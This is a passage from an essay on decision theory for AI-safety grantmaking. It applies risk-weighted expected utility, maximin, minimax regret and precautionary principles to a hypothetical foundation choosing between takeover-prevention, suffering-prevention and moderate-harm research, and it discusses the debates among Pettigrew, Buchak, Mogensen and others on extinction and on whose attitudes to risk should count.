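Rejecting the sure-thing principle also has a practical drawback, because people who follow REU should sometimes refuse free information. In the earlier treaty example, the funder with the squared function scores the bold policy at 77 and the cautious one at 70 while the treaty is undecided. Suppose the funder could learn whether the treaty has failed before choosing. The funder knows that it would choose the cautious policy after bad news, so accepting the offer means ending up with the cautious plan, worth 70. By its own standards, the funder does better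 to decline. Buchak defends avoiding information on the grounds that it might be misleading, but this example involves no such risk. The result is awkward for a foundation that funds research, since much of what it pays for is information.

### When caution favours extinction

The most disturbing consequence of REU is that it can count against human survival. Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024) imagines a donor with three options. The donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces extinction risk, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity within a century. There are four possible futures:

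| Future | Description | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | A billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time, nearly all with extraordinarily good lives | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | Long but mediocre, or happy but much shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity ends within a century, after mediocre lives | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
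| Long and miserable | As long and as populous as the happy future, but nearly everyone suffers constantly | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion to their initial values.

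A gift to the Happy Future Fund raises expected value by about a billion units, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by about as much. But if the risk function is p^k and k is 1.5 or more, the order reverses, and the Quiet End Foundation comes first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. A donor doesn't have to be unusually timid to rank them this way. If k is 1.6, a donor would prefer creating 35 happy lives for certain to an even chance of creating 100, which many people would find sensible.

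Pettigrew thinks the conclusion that we should give to the Quiet End Foundation must be wrong, but he can't find the faulty step in the argument. He presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and make it a good one.

A short derivation shows where the result comes from. Let the long happy future have utility U and probability p, and the long miserable one utility −U and probability s. The other two futures are so small by comparison that we can treat both as zero. Then:

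REU = −U + r(1 − s)U + r(p)U

Preventing a little extinction multiplies both p and s by 1 + e, where e is a tiny number. With r(p) = p^k, the last term rises by about k × p^k × e × U. The term before it falls by about k × s × e × U, provided s is small and k is not very large. So preventing extinction is an improvement only if:

p^k > s

For someone neutral about risk, the condition holds whenever the happy future is more likely than the miserable one. Risk aversion shrinks the left side without changing the right. With Pettigrew's probabilities, the condition fails once k is above 1.4, or about 1.41 if the middling future is counted. The current risk of extinction doesn't appear in the condition, so Pettigrew gets the same result at every level of extinction risk he tries.

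One objection is that a billion years of misery is far less likely than 1 in 10 million. If so, the argument fails, because the middling future is no longer negligible. Preventing extinction also makes that future more likely, and once the chance of misery is well below 1 in 100 million, this gain alone outweighs the added misery at any ordinary level of risk aversion. Another objection is that a happy future contains art, science and other achievements whose value goes beyond pleasure, and that nothing comparable makes a miserable future worse. By the same derivation, these achievements would have to make the happy future roughly three times as good as the miserable one is bad for the Happy Future Fund to be the better choice at an exponent of 1.5, and roughly nine times at 1.6.

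The argument is also weaker if a happy future is more likely. In the running example, flourishing has a 50% chance and astronomical suffering has a 1% chance, so the limit on k is about 6.6. At that exponent, a donor would give up a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to save ten for certain. This limit still understates the case for survival, because it treats the damaged future as worthless. If the damaged future keeps its utility of 60, takeover prevention remains an improvement until k reaches about 40.

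So Pettigrew's conclusion doesn't carry over to the foundation's numbers, although it would if the foundation described the future differently. The example puts every flourishing future in a single row with a utility of 100. If the foundation instead thought that nearly all the value lay in a few vast interstellar civilisations, that these were very unlikely, and that equally vast dystopias were possible, its numbers would look more like Pettigrew's. Anyone who uses astronomical stakes to argue for work against extinction should therefore check whether the argument still holds under modest risk aversion.

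### Replies to Pettigrew

One of the two main replies Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) make in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* is that the case for such strong risk aversion is poorly motivated. They are responding to Pettigrew's further claim that even a risk-neutral donor should act cautiously for the sake of others who are more risk-averse. If they are right, a risk-neutral donor can ignore the argument, but it still applies to anyone who is risk-averse themselves, and Pettigrew cites evidence that most people are.

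Their other reply is more useful to a funder. Someone who fears a long miserable future can try to prevent the misery without preventing the future, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. If two projects reduce the chance of that future equally, the one that replaces it with a tolerable future is better than one that replaces it with extinction, whatever the donor's attitude to risk. In the running example with the squared function, suffering prevention gains 0.40 when its 0.2 points go to extinction and would gain 0.61 if they went to the damaged future.

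Such a funder would also have reason to switch from takeover prevention to suffering prevention long before takeover prevention did net harm. With the squared function, suffering prevention ranks higher once the value of astronomical suffering falls to about −307, while takeover prevention does net harm only once that value falls to about −5,800. Pettigrew considers a version in which both charities also improve whatever future remains. At an exponent of 1.5, a modest improvement is enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead, but for more risk-averse donors the improvement must be much larger.

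One might answer that misery can always return, and only extinction rules it out for good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh respond that trying to bring about extinction would probably make misery more likely. A voluntary end to humanity would need everyone to take part, so any realistic attempt would involve violence or reckless technology, and it could fail halfway. One of their examples is rushed AI development, since an advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone. This response seems right, and it shows that the model is unrealistic in assuming that the Quiet End Foundation moves probability neatly from every other future into a painless extinction. The response doesn't change the mathematics of REU, but it removes most of the practical reason to worry that a cautious donor should support extinction.

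Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a stranger problem. Suppose there are two inhabited planets, with a 30% chance that both become dystopias (−100 each) and a 70% chance that both become utopias (100 each). With the squared function, the gamble on either planet scores −2, worse than the 0 for an empty planet. People on the first planet can end their own civilisation now, or delay doing so in case they develop a way to reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there too. The technology has a 50% chance of working. Ending their civilisation now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting can only help them stop a gamble they disapprove of.

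This happens because waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this changes the weights of the others. The weight of the worst outcome falls from 0.51 to 0.28, but the weight of the best falls further, from 0.49 to 0.12. Alignment research often creates options of this kind, such as a reliable way to shut down an AI that may never need it. A funder who uses REU has to work out how an extra option changes the whole distribution of outcomes, and can't assume the option is worth having just because nobody is forced to use it.

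## Ranking agendas by their worst cases

Under risk-weighted expected utility, a large enough chance of something good can still outweigh a slightly higher chance of catastrophe. Some people think this is a mistake when the catastrophe is terrible enough, or when nobody knows how likely it is. They recommend focusing on the worst case instead. But there are several rules for doing that, and each of the foundation's three teams ranks first under one of them.

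### The worst outcome

Maximin is the rule to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. It requires a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities. Astronomical suffering remains possible whichever team gets the money, so the worst outcome of every option has a utility of −100. Maximin therefore ranks the three teams equally, and no higher than doing nothing. Risk-weighted expected utility gives the same tie if the risk function assigns zero to every probability below 1, because the formula then reduces to the worst utility.

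Describing the outcomes in more detail would break the tie, but it wouldn't help us choose well. Nick Bostrom points out that if extinction is possible whatever we do, maximin implies that we should make life before extinction as pleasant as we can. Similarly, maximin would rank a project that made the worst future very slightly milder above one that made it far less likely.

An obvious fix is to minimise the probability of the worst outcome, astronomical suffering. That probability is 0.8% with suffering prevention, 1% with moderate-harm reduction or no new work, and 1.011% with takeover prevention. Suffering prevention now ranks first, and takeover prevention ranks below doing no new work. But the rule is extreme, because even a team that was certain to remove the entire 10% risk of extinction would rank below doing no new work, since the chance of astronomical suffering would rise to 1.11%.

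Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that a formal version of this rule, adapted from the philosopher Martin Peterson, conflicts with the very modest condition that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. Under the rule, an option with a higher chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, and options with equal chances are equally acceptable. Moderate-harm reduction leaves the chance of astronomical suffering at 1%, so the rule treats it as no better than doing nothing, even though it turns some damaged futures into flourishing ones.

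The proof doesn't assume exact probabilities, or even that people can compare every pair of outcomes, so supporters can't avoid its conclusion by applying the rule only under deep uncertainty. They could rank reducing moderate harm above doing nothing by letting less terrible outcomes break ties, but Stewart also proves a conflict for a second version of the rule, which has no clause about ties.

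### The worst estimate

So far the foundation has known exactly how much probability each team would move. Suppose it has only a range for each (the ranges are invented, like the other numbers):

- Takeover prevention might cut extinction risk by as much as 2.5 points or raise it by 0.5, for instance by giving an AI company false confidence.
- Suffering prevention moves between 0 and 0.4 points from astronomical suffering to extinction.
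- Moderate-harm reduction moves between 1 and 2 points from the damaged future to the flourishing one.

The middle of each range is the figure the foundation used before. Multiplying by the utility gaps gives a range of expected gains:

| Team | Lowest expected gain | Middle | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover prevention | −0.40 | 0.80 | 2.01 |
| Moderate-harm reduction | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
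| Suffering prevention | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A rule called alpha-maximin is designed for ranges like these. It scores an option by mixing its lowest and highest expected values, where α is the weight on the highest:

score = (1 − α) × lowest expected value + α × highest expected value

Buchak illustrates this rule with the trip to the beach. The trip has an expected value of 4.7 if we use the probabilities of a forecaster who thinks hot weather is likely, and 3.3 if we use those of a more pessimistic forecaster. α is the weight given to the higher value, so someone with an α of 0.25 values the trip at (0.75 × 3.3) + (0.25 × 4.7) = 3.65. An α below 0.5 counts as ambiguity aversion, and an α of 0 means judging every option by its lowest expected value.

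A foundation with an α of 0 should fund moderate-harm reduction, the only team certain to do some good. Takeover prevention ranks first once α passes about 0.4, so a mildly ambiguity-averse foundation would still choose it. The foundation could drop suffering prevention whatever α it uses, because that team's highest gain only equals the lowest gain from moderate-harm reduction.

These results assume the ambiguity is about what the teams will achieve. Suppose instead that the foundation is sure what fraction of its target each team removes, but doesn't know whether extinction risk is 3% or 20%. The 20% forecast then gives the lowest expected value, with gains of 1.61 from takeover prevention, 0.53 from moderate-harm reduction and 0.18 from suffering prevention, so an α of 0 now favours takeover prevention.

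### Minimax regret

A funder who follows minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given situation is how far it falls short of the best option available there.

Minimax regret can disagree with maximin even in simple cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save the lake, or whether it will recover or die regardless. The lake's death has a utility of −12, and the chemical does 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water.

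| Choice | Chemical saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, while the worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because the largest regret from adding it is 5, while doing nothing has a regret of 7 if the chemical would have saved the lake. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice, since precaution means avoiding the worst result. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits a cautious choice gives up.

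For the foundation, an option's regret is largest when its own effect is at its lowest and a rival's is at its highest. If the teams' effects can vary independently, the largest regrets are:

- takeover prevention: 0.80 − (−0.40) = 1.20;
- moderate-harm reduction: 2.01 − 0.40 = 1.61;
- suffering prevention: 2.01 − 0 = 2.01.

Takeover prevention ranks first because passing over a very successful takeover team would be a bigger loss than funding a failed one. Doing nothing does as badly as suffering prevention, with a largest regret of 2.01. (Splitting the money can reduce regret further.)

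Under minimax regret, an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose a fourth team would gain 1.50 if takeover prevention backfires as badly as it can, and nothing otherwise. Takeover prevention's largest regret rises to 1.90, while that of moderate-harm reduction stays at 1.61. The foundation should then switch to moderate-harm reduction, although it would not fund the new team, whose largest regret is 2.01. This violates a standard consistency condition, that removing other options should never make an acceptable option unacceptable. A defender can reply that regret measures missed opportunities, so a new one should matter. In practice, a foundation using minimax regret should be careful about which proposals it includes in the comparison.

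### A laboratory that has to commit early

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses minimax regret to decide how an AI company should divide its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. By default, the company puts 50% of its computing power into making AI more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe under this default rather than estimating it from data. A regulator can change these shares, but in the main case customers can't lose more than the equivalent of 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive in that period, and no capability milestone can be delayed by more than a year.

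The regulator has to fix the shares without knowing which of 13 accounts of safety research is true. In one account, the research is only a quarter as productive as expected. In another, it loses much of its value as models become stronger. The calculation works as follows:

1. For each account, find the affordable division with the lowest chance of catastrophe. An informed regulator would choose this one.
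2. Take every division that is affordable under all 13 accounts, and work out how much higher its chance of catastrophe is than the informed choice's under each account.
3. Choose the division for which the largest of these differences is smallest.

The answer is to raise the safety share from 5% to about 14%. If customers can use all the computing power that becomes free when the period ends, the increase comes from customers, and the largest regret is 5.90 percentage points. If they can't use any more than before, the increase comes entirely from capability research, and the largest regret is 4.86 points.

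Nearly all of that regret comes from the possibility that safety work also advances capabilities. In the ten accounts without this side effect, the fixed choice is at most 0.15 points worse than the informed one, or 0.28 points if the regulator can impose larger losses on customers. Committing early does little harm in these accounts because the delay and lost services from each division don't depend on how well the safety research works, so the regulator knows in advance which divisions are acceptable. Those divisions also rank in nearly the same order whether or not the research is productive. If safety work speeds up capabilities, however, it causes less delay and smaller losses for customers. An informed regulator would use that extra room to get more safety, but one who has already committed can't.

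In this model, learning whether safety work advances capabilities removes the 5.90 points of regret, while learning whether its productivity is weak removes none. This assumes that the regulator could learn either fact perfectly and for free.

A choice can have low regret and still be very risky. If safety research is a quarter as productive as expected, the fixed choice that takes computing power from customers leaves a 96.75% chance of catastrophe but has no regret, because no affordable choice would have done better. Gan notes that differences in probability shrink as the probabilities approach 100%. The results cover only shares that stay constant over the period, and they rely on an assumption about how danger grows with capability.

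The foundation can't expect such small regrets, because the best team to fund depends on the facts. If it funds a single team, the smallest regret it can achieve is 1.20, which is more than the 0.80 it expects takeover prevention to gain.

### Worst cases and suffering-focused ethics

Worst-case reasoning is separate from suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, although people often associate the two. Suffering-focused ethics is about how good or bad outcomes are, while worst-case rules are about how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, so a person can hold either without the other.

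A fund associated with the Center on Long-Term Risk ran into this confusion when it described its mission as addressing "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from AI. A critic pointed out that the definition then in use would count a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones as an s-risk. The critic thought such a future, with one unhappy individual for every ten billion happy ones, would be wonderful. One of the fund's managers agreed to change the wording. The managers disagreed among themselves about whether such a future would be better than extinction, and the fund tried to avoid grants that were slightly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. The Center has since changed its definition of an s-risk.

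A funder can't apply a worst-case rule without first deciding which outcome is worst. One who thinks extinction is worse than even a future of astronomical suffering, and who wants to minimise the chance of the worst outcome, would rank takeover prevention first and suffering prevention last, below doing nothing.

Conversely, a worst-case rule can lead a suffering-focused funder to reject suffering prevention. Suppose the utility of astronomical suffering is −1,000. Suffering prevention easily has the highest expected gain, at 2.00. But its lowest gain is still 0, because the team might achieve nothing, so a funder with an α of 0 should still choose moderate-harm reduction, however terrible the suffering is. Minimax regret does respond to the change in values. Suffering prevention now has the smallest maximum regret, at 1.76, compared with 3.60 for moderate-harm reduction and 4.35 for takeover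 prevention.

### The case for precaution

The most careful defence of maximin limits it to special circumstances. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, a paper on regulating risks that nobody can quantify, Sunstein (2024) gives an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, B seems the sensible choice.

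Gardiner builds on conditions that the political philosopher John Rawls set out for using maximin. His "core precautionary principle" recommends it when:

- reliable probabilities are unavailable;
- the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

Gardiner argues that when these conditions hold, running the risk "might well seem like a foolhardy and thereby extreme option". *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that precaution has such a core. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions better, and that we can't rank them as stronger or weaker versions of one principle.

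Even if Gardiner is right, the foundation's choice doesn't meet his conditions. None of its teams can guarantee an acceptable minimum, because astronomical suffering and extinction remain possible whichever it funds. A government deciding whether to ban a dangerous kind of AI may be closer to Gardiner's case, since a ban might remove the danger. But it is hard to say that the government cares little about the gains it would give up. Sunstein thinks that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth.

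The condition about probabilities more plausibly applies. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which we can measure, from uncertainty, which we can't. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Treating all the possibilities as equally likely would be just as arbitrary as picking one.

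Many economists argue that people reveal probabilities through their choices, even when they can't state them. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. His point also answers the familiar objection that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because that objection presupposes that the chooser has probabilities, and maximin is meant for people without them.

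Complete ignorance is rare, however. Sunstein accepts that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk disagreed enormously, but their figures of 0.12% and 20% still exclude many possibilities. A range can sometimes settle a question without any special rule. A regulation that costs $100 million is worth having if its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion. The foundation can use the same reasoning to prefer moderate-harm reduction to doing nothing. It needs a view about how to treat ambiguity only when comparing moderate-harm reduction with takeover prevention.

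Irreversibility is another reason for caution. Some defenders of precautionary principles argue that we should take special care to prevent harms we can't undo or compensate for, of which extinction is the clearest example. A funder who neglects slanted advice today may be able to pay for a remedy later, which is impossible after extinction. This is a good reason to prioritise the two worst outcomes over repairable damage, but it doesn't help to choose between those two. Expected value also already accounts for permanence if the utility of extinction reflects the loss of the whole future. Prioritising irreversible harms also conflicts with judging grants by their lowest expected gain, since that rule favours the team working on moderate harms.

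*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) applies worst-case reasoning to alignment research. It argues that wrongly rejecting a method that would have worked only delays the benefits of safe AI, while wrongly trusting a method that fails could be catastrophic. Researchers should therefore prefer the first mistake and make as few risky assumptions as possible. This is sensible advice for deciding whether an AI is safe to release, but it is less convincing for deciding which research to fund. Other people may build powerful AI in the meantime, and if a funder has passed over the one method that would have worked, the result could be the same catastrophe.

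Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, but finds it attractive under four conditions. Under two of these, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also recommend eliminating the worst case, because it is likely enough or bad enough, so they don't support maximin as a separate rule. Much of the argument in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) doesn't support it either. Two of that principle's three foundations are that people sometimes underrate the expected value of enormous losses, and that politicians put off precautions with immediate costs and distant benefits. A funder can correct for both errors and still maximise expected value.

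### Objections to worst-case rules

Worst-case rules are very sensitive to which possibilities someone has thought to list. If the foundation decides that takeover prevention could cut extinction risk by at most 1.5 points instead of 2.5, the largest regret from choosing moderate-harm reduction falls to 0.81, and moderate-harm reduction now ranks above takeover prevention. The ends of a range matter more to these rules than its middle does to an expected-value maximiser, and the ends are usually the hardest part to estimate.

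Adding a bad possibility can have just as large an effect. Suppose that, in the worst case, moderate-harm reduction moves one point from the damaged future to the flourishing one but also moves another from the damaged future to extinction because it removes useful warnings. Its lowest gain becomes 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and suffering prevention ranks first at an α of 0. If a critic then thought of a way for suffering prevention to backfire, perhaps because AIs take more risks in bargaining when failure is less destructive, doing nothing would rank first.

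The usual remedy is to consider only plausible threats. Hopster lists several versions, including the philosopher Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". But dismissing a threat as too far-fetched looks like a judgement about probability, which worst-case rules were supposed to avoid. One reply is that scientific considerations such as precedent, analogy and coherence can make a threat plausible without giving it a probability. That may work for threats with a known mechanism, like a reversed reward sign, but it is harder to apply to AI systems that nobody has built yet.

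Another objection is that worst-case rules lead people to neglect likely harms. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. Eliminating any of them is expensive, so a society that follows maximin may spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the harms it should expect. Alignment funders could make the same mistake by always moving money to the worst scenario anyone has proposed.

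To avoid this, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much the funder would lose by guarding against it. Neither question requires probabilities. Moderate-harm reduction's lowest gain is 0.80 higher than takeover prevention's, but its highest gain is 1.21 lower. By that comparison, choosing moderate-harm reduction out of caution gives up more than it protects, so the foundation would need a reason to give the low estimate more weight. That reason would be easier to find if the downside were an intolerable loss instead of a modest one.

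The last objection is that precaution leads to paralysis. Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* argues that every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so a universal demand for precaution forbids them all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply that most precautionary principles apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. In the foundation's case, paralysis comes from considering only the lowest estimates. Giving the highest estimate a sixth of the weight is enough to make takeover prevention better than doing nothing. Minimax regret also avoids paralysis, because doing nothing risks missing a gain of 2.01.

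Risk-weighted expected utility may better suit funders drawn to these rules because they dread the worst outcomes. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers it as an alternative to the strong precautionary principle, one that often supports similar policies but also accounts for the downsides of precautions. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) adds that risk-avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than ambiguity aversion. In the running example, moderate aversion to risk in the state of the world favours takeover prevention, while strong aversion to ambiguity about a grant's effects favours the team that works on moderate harms.

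## Whose attitude to risk should count

Most of the people who stand to gain or lose from the foundation's grant have no say in it, and many are not yet born. The foundation may know its own attitude to risk and still doubt that it should apply that attitude to them.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma 2022) describes three policies for someone who chooses for others. They could use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own, use one attitude that morality requires of everybody, such as risk neutrality, or defer to the people affected. Suppose a doctor must choose for an unconscious patient between a treatment that is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The second treatment shortens life by 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral doctor would choose it, but a cautious patient might have refused it.

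People have no settled practice about whose attitude to risk to follow when choosing for someone else. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's choices for others had little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. Choosing for someone else made people more cautious in some settings and bolder in others.

The case for deferring depends partly on what a risk attitude is. Suppose the doctor gambles and the patient loses no years of life. The patient has lost nothing if their caution was only a method of getting more life, but the doctor did them some wrong if they also minded being exposed to the danger. Buchak takes caution to be a method, and Thoma argues that this weakens the case for deference. Someone who always picks the left-hand of two identical lettuces has no complaint if a friend brings home the other one. Caution may be a deeper part of a person's character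 than a habit like this, but even a cautious person might be happy for a bolder one to act for them.

### Buchak's Risk Principle

Buchak nevertheless defends deference. When the chooser doesn't know the other person's attitude, her Risk Principle says to assume the person has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes Buchak's example of an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat cures a spasm but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice leaves mild or moderate pain in either case. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

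Buchak suggests that the most caution still "within reason" is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half. The risk function then gives an even chance a weight of one sixth, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. Someone this cautious would give up an even chance of saving 600 people to save just over 100 for certain.

Buchak concludes that choices which mainly affect future people should be very cautious, because nobody knows those people's attitudes to risk. In the running example, takeover prevention still comes first at Buchak's limit, so the foundation can fund that team without deciding whose attitude counts. If it put astronomical suffering at −300 instead of −100, it would have to decide, because a risk-neutral foundation should still choose takeover prevention but one at Buchak's limit should choose suffering prevention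 (1.53 against 1.40).

Buchak defends the default on the grounds that nobody could fault us for being too cautious on their behalf, as long as our caution is reasonable. That seems doubtful, since a patient who would gladly have risked surgery can resent a doctor who never offered it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out two policies that are more even-handed. We could average all reasonable attitudes, or rank one option above another only when every reasonable attitude does.

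Buchak (2026) argued in a July conference talk that making a risky choice for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among many. Thoma discusses an earlier argument of this kind, in which a gamble distributes benefits among the people a patient might become, and concern for the worst-off of them favours caution. Thoma objects that this argument seems to favour caution just as much when we know the patient would take the gamble, although Buchak says we should defer to the patient in that case.

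### The roped hikers

Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* extends the principle to groups. In its example, eight hikers are roped together on a snowy mountain. The leader has no time to consult the others and must either turn back or climb a dangerous stretch where a fall would badly injure everyone. All eight agree on the odds and on how good each outcome would be, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even though the other five would go on.

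Pettigrew averages the group's risk functions, with extra weight for cautious members, and applies this only where somebody could be harmed. He doesn't give the cautious a veto. A government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people think the danger outweighs the benefits, and we shouldn't ignore strong evidence that someone enjoys risk just because there is a one in a million chance that they don't.

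Some invented numbers show how this works. Let reaching the summit be worth 100, turning back 60 and injury 0, with a 70% chance of success. To a neutral hiker the climb is worth 70, and to one with the squared risk function it is worth 49. With five neutral hikers and three cautious ones:

- equal weights give (5 × 70 + 3 × 49) / 8 ≈ 62, so the group climbs;
- double weight for the cautious gives (5 × 70 + 6 × 49) / 11 ≈ 59, so it turns back.

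If only one hiker were cautious, double weight would give 65 and the group would climb.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler idea explains the case, namely that we shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. Their explanation seems better, and it gives the foundation less reason to imitate the most cautious people, because humanity already faces the danger of AI takeover and the foundation is trying to reduce it. The duty to get consent would apply more directly to a company building the AI, or to a grant that might backfire.

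### Mogensen's argument about adding up interests

Pettigrew combines people's attitudes to risk into one risk function and applies it to their total welfare. A funder could instead work out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own attitude, and add up the results. Mogensen (2024) argues that only this alternative respects people's attitudes, and that it fails when the choice affects who will exist.

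The 2022 version of the paper has a simple case with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both use the squared risk function:

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 5 | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 5 |
| Toss the coin | Afryea 11, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 11 |

Tossing the coin raises total welfare from 10 to 11 however it lands, so the toss is better by Pettigrew's method. But the toss is worth only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each person, who would much rather keep a certain 5. The values of their separate prospects add up to 10 without the toss and 5.5 with it.

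If the aim is to respect the pair's attitudes, it's hard to justify doing what neither of them wants. But respecting their wishes means accepting that total welfare is certain to be lower. A utilitarian who cares only about the total can't accept that, and Pettigrew's argument about hastening extinction was aimed at utilitarians.

Pettigrew replies that the risk attitude we use is the only thing we need to justify to people, because morality settles how good the outcomes are and evidence settles how likely they are. Mogensen answers that in cases like this the total favours the same choice under every risk function. Telling Afryea and Beom-seok that we used their risk attitudes would therefore be a poor excuse.

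The more serious problem comes when some people exist in only some possible futures. Mogensen argues that a person who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so we can't calculate what a gamble is worth to them. Some philosophers do assign zero, but Mogensen finds this no more credible than saying logic has a temperature.

A funder might try to avoid the problem by treating each possible population separately. The method first adds up its members' prospects, assuming that population exists, and then applies the risk function across populations. Mogensen rejects this with an example from Timothy Luke Williamson, in which three states are equally likely and everyone again uses the squared function:

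| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Never exists |

Each state has a different population, and total welfare in the three states is 4, 10 and 10, so the score is 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. Suppose Csaba also exists in state 3, with a life worth living at a welfare of 1. States 2 and 3 then have the same population, and the method values each member's prospects across both states at 2.5 for Afryea, 2.5 for Beom-seok and 0.25 for Csaba. Adding this good life lowers the score to 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56, because the method now applies caution twice.

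Mogensen knows of no method that avoids such results and still respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed, though this doesn't prove that none exists. But anyone who says that respect for future people requires great caution needs such a method, and so far nobody has supplied one.

### The non-identity argument

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a different difficulty, that our choices can affect future people's attitudes to risk. They build on the non-identity problem, the observation that many choices change who will exist as well as how well people live.

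Suppose a woman could have a child in her turbulent twenties, who would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or she could wait and have a different child in her settled thirties, who would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. If she should defer to the attitude of whichever child she has, then she chooses wrongly either way, because the cautious child's attitude favors waiting and the bold child's favors not waiting.

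The obvious repair is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist under it, but this leads to odd advice too. Suppose any child she has will be equally likely to be very happy (100) or very unhappy (0), and a quiet suburb would add 5 to either result. A suburban child would grow up cautious and use the squared function, while a city child would grow up bold and use the square root. The suburb then scores 30 and the city 71. She should move to the city, even though a child there has the same chances of slightly worse lives. (The numbers are invented, but the case is theirs.)

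Alignment research could have effects like these. A secure, flourishing society may raise bolder people than a damaged one, and the makers of digital minds might choose those minds' attitudes. Pettigrew argues that we should avoid a risk if every population that might exist would reject it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that these possible populations will often agree. The populations may agree about the foundation's choice, though, because takeover prevention ranks first for a wide range of attitudes to risk under the example's original utilities.

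### People now alive and public money

A funder can accept both arguments and still respect the attitudes of people who already exist. Mogensen thinks it reasonable to treat those attitudes as one moral consideration among several, but a largely irrelevant one for choices about the distant future. They may matter more for choices about AI, because a takeover within the next few decades would kill or disempower many people now alive.

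The problem with the coin toss also matters less for extinction. Afryea and Beom-seok disagreed with the total because one person's loss was the other's gain, but extinction would harm everyone at once. If everyone shares an outcome and has the same risk function, both ways of adding up interests give the same ranking. Moderate harms are more like the coin toss, since a chatbot's bad advice can ruin one user and leave another unharmed.

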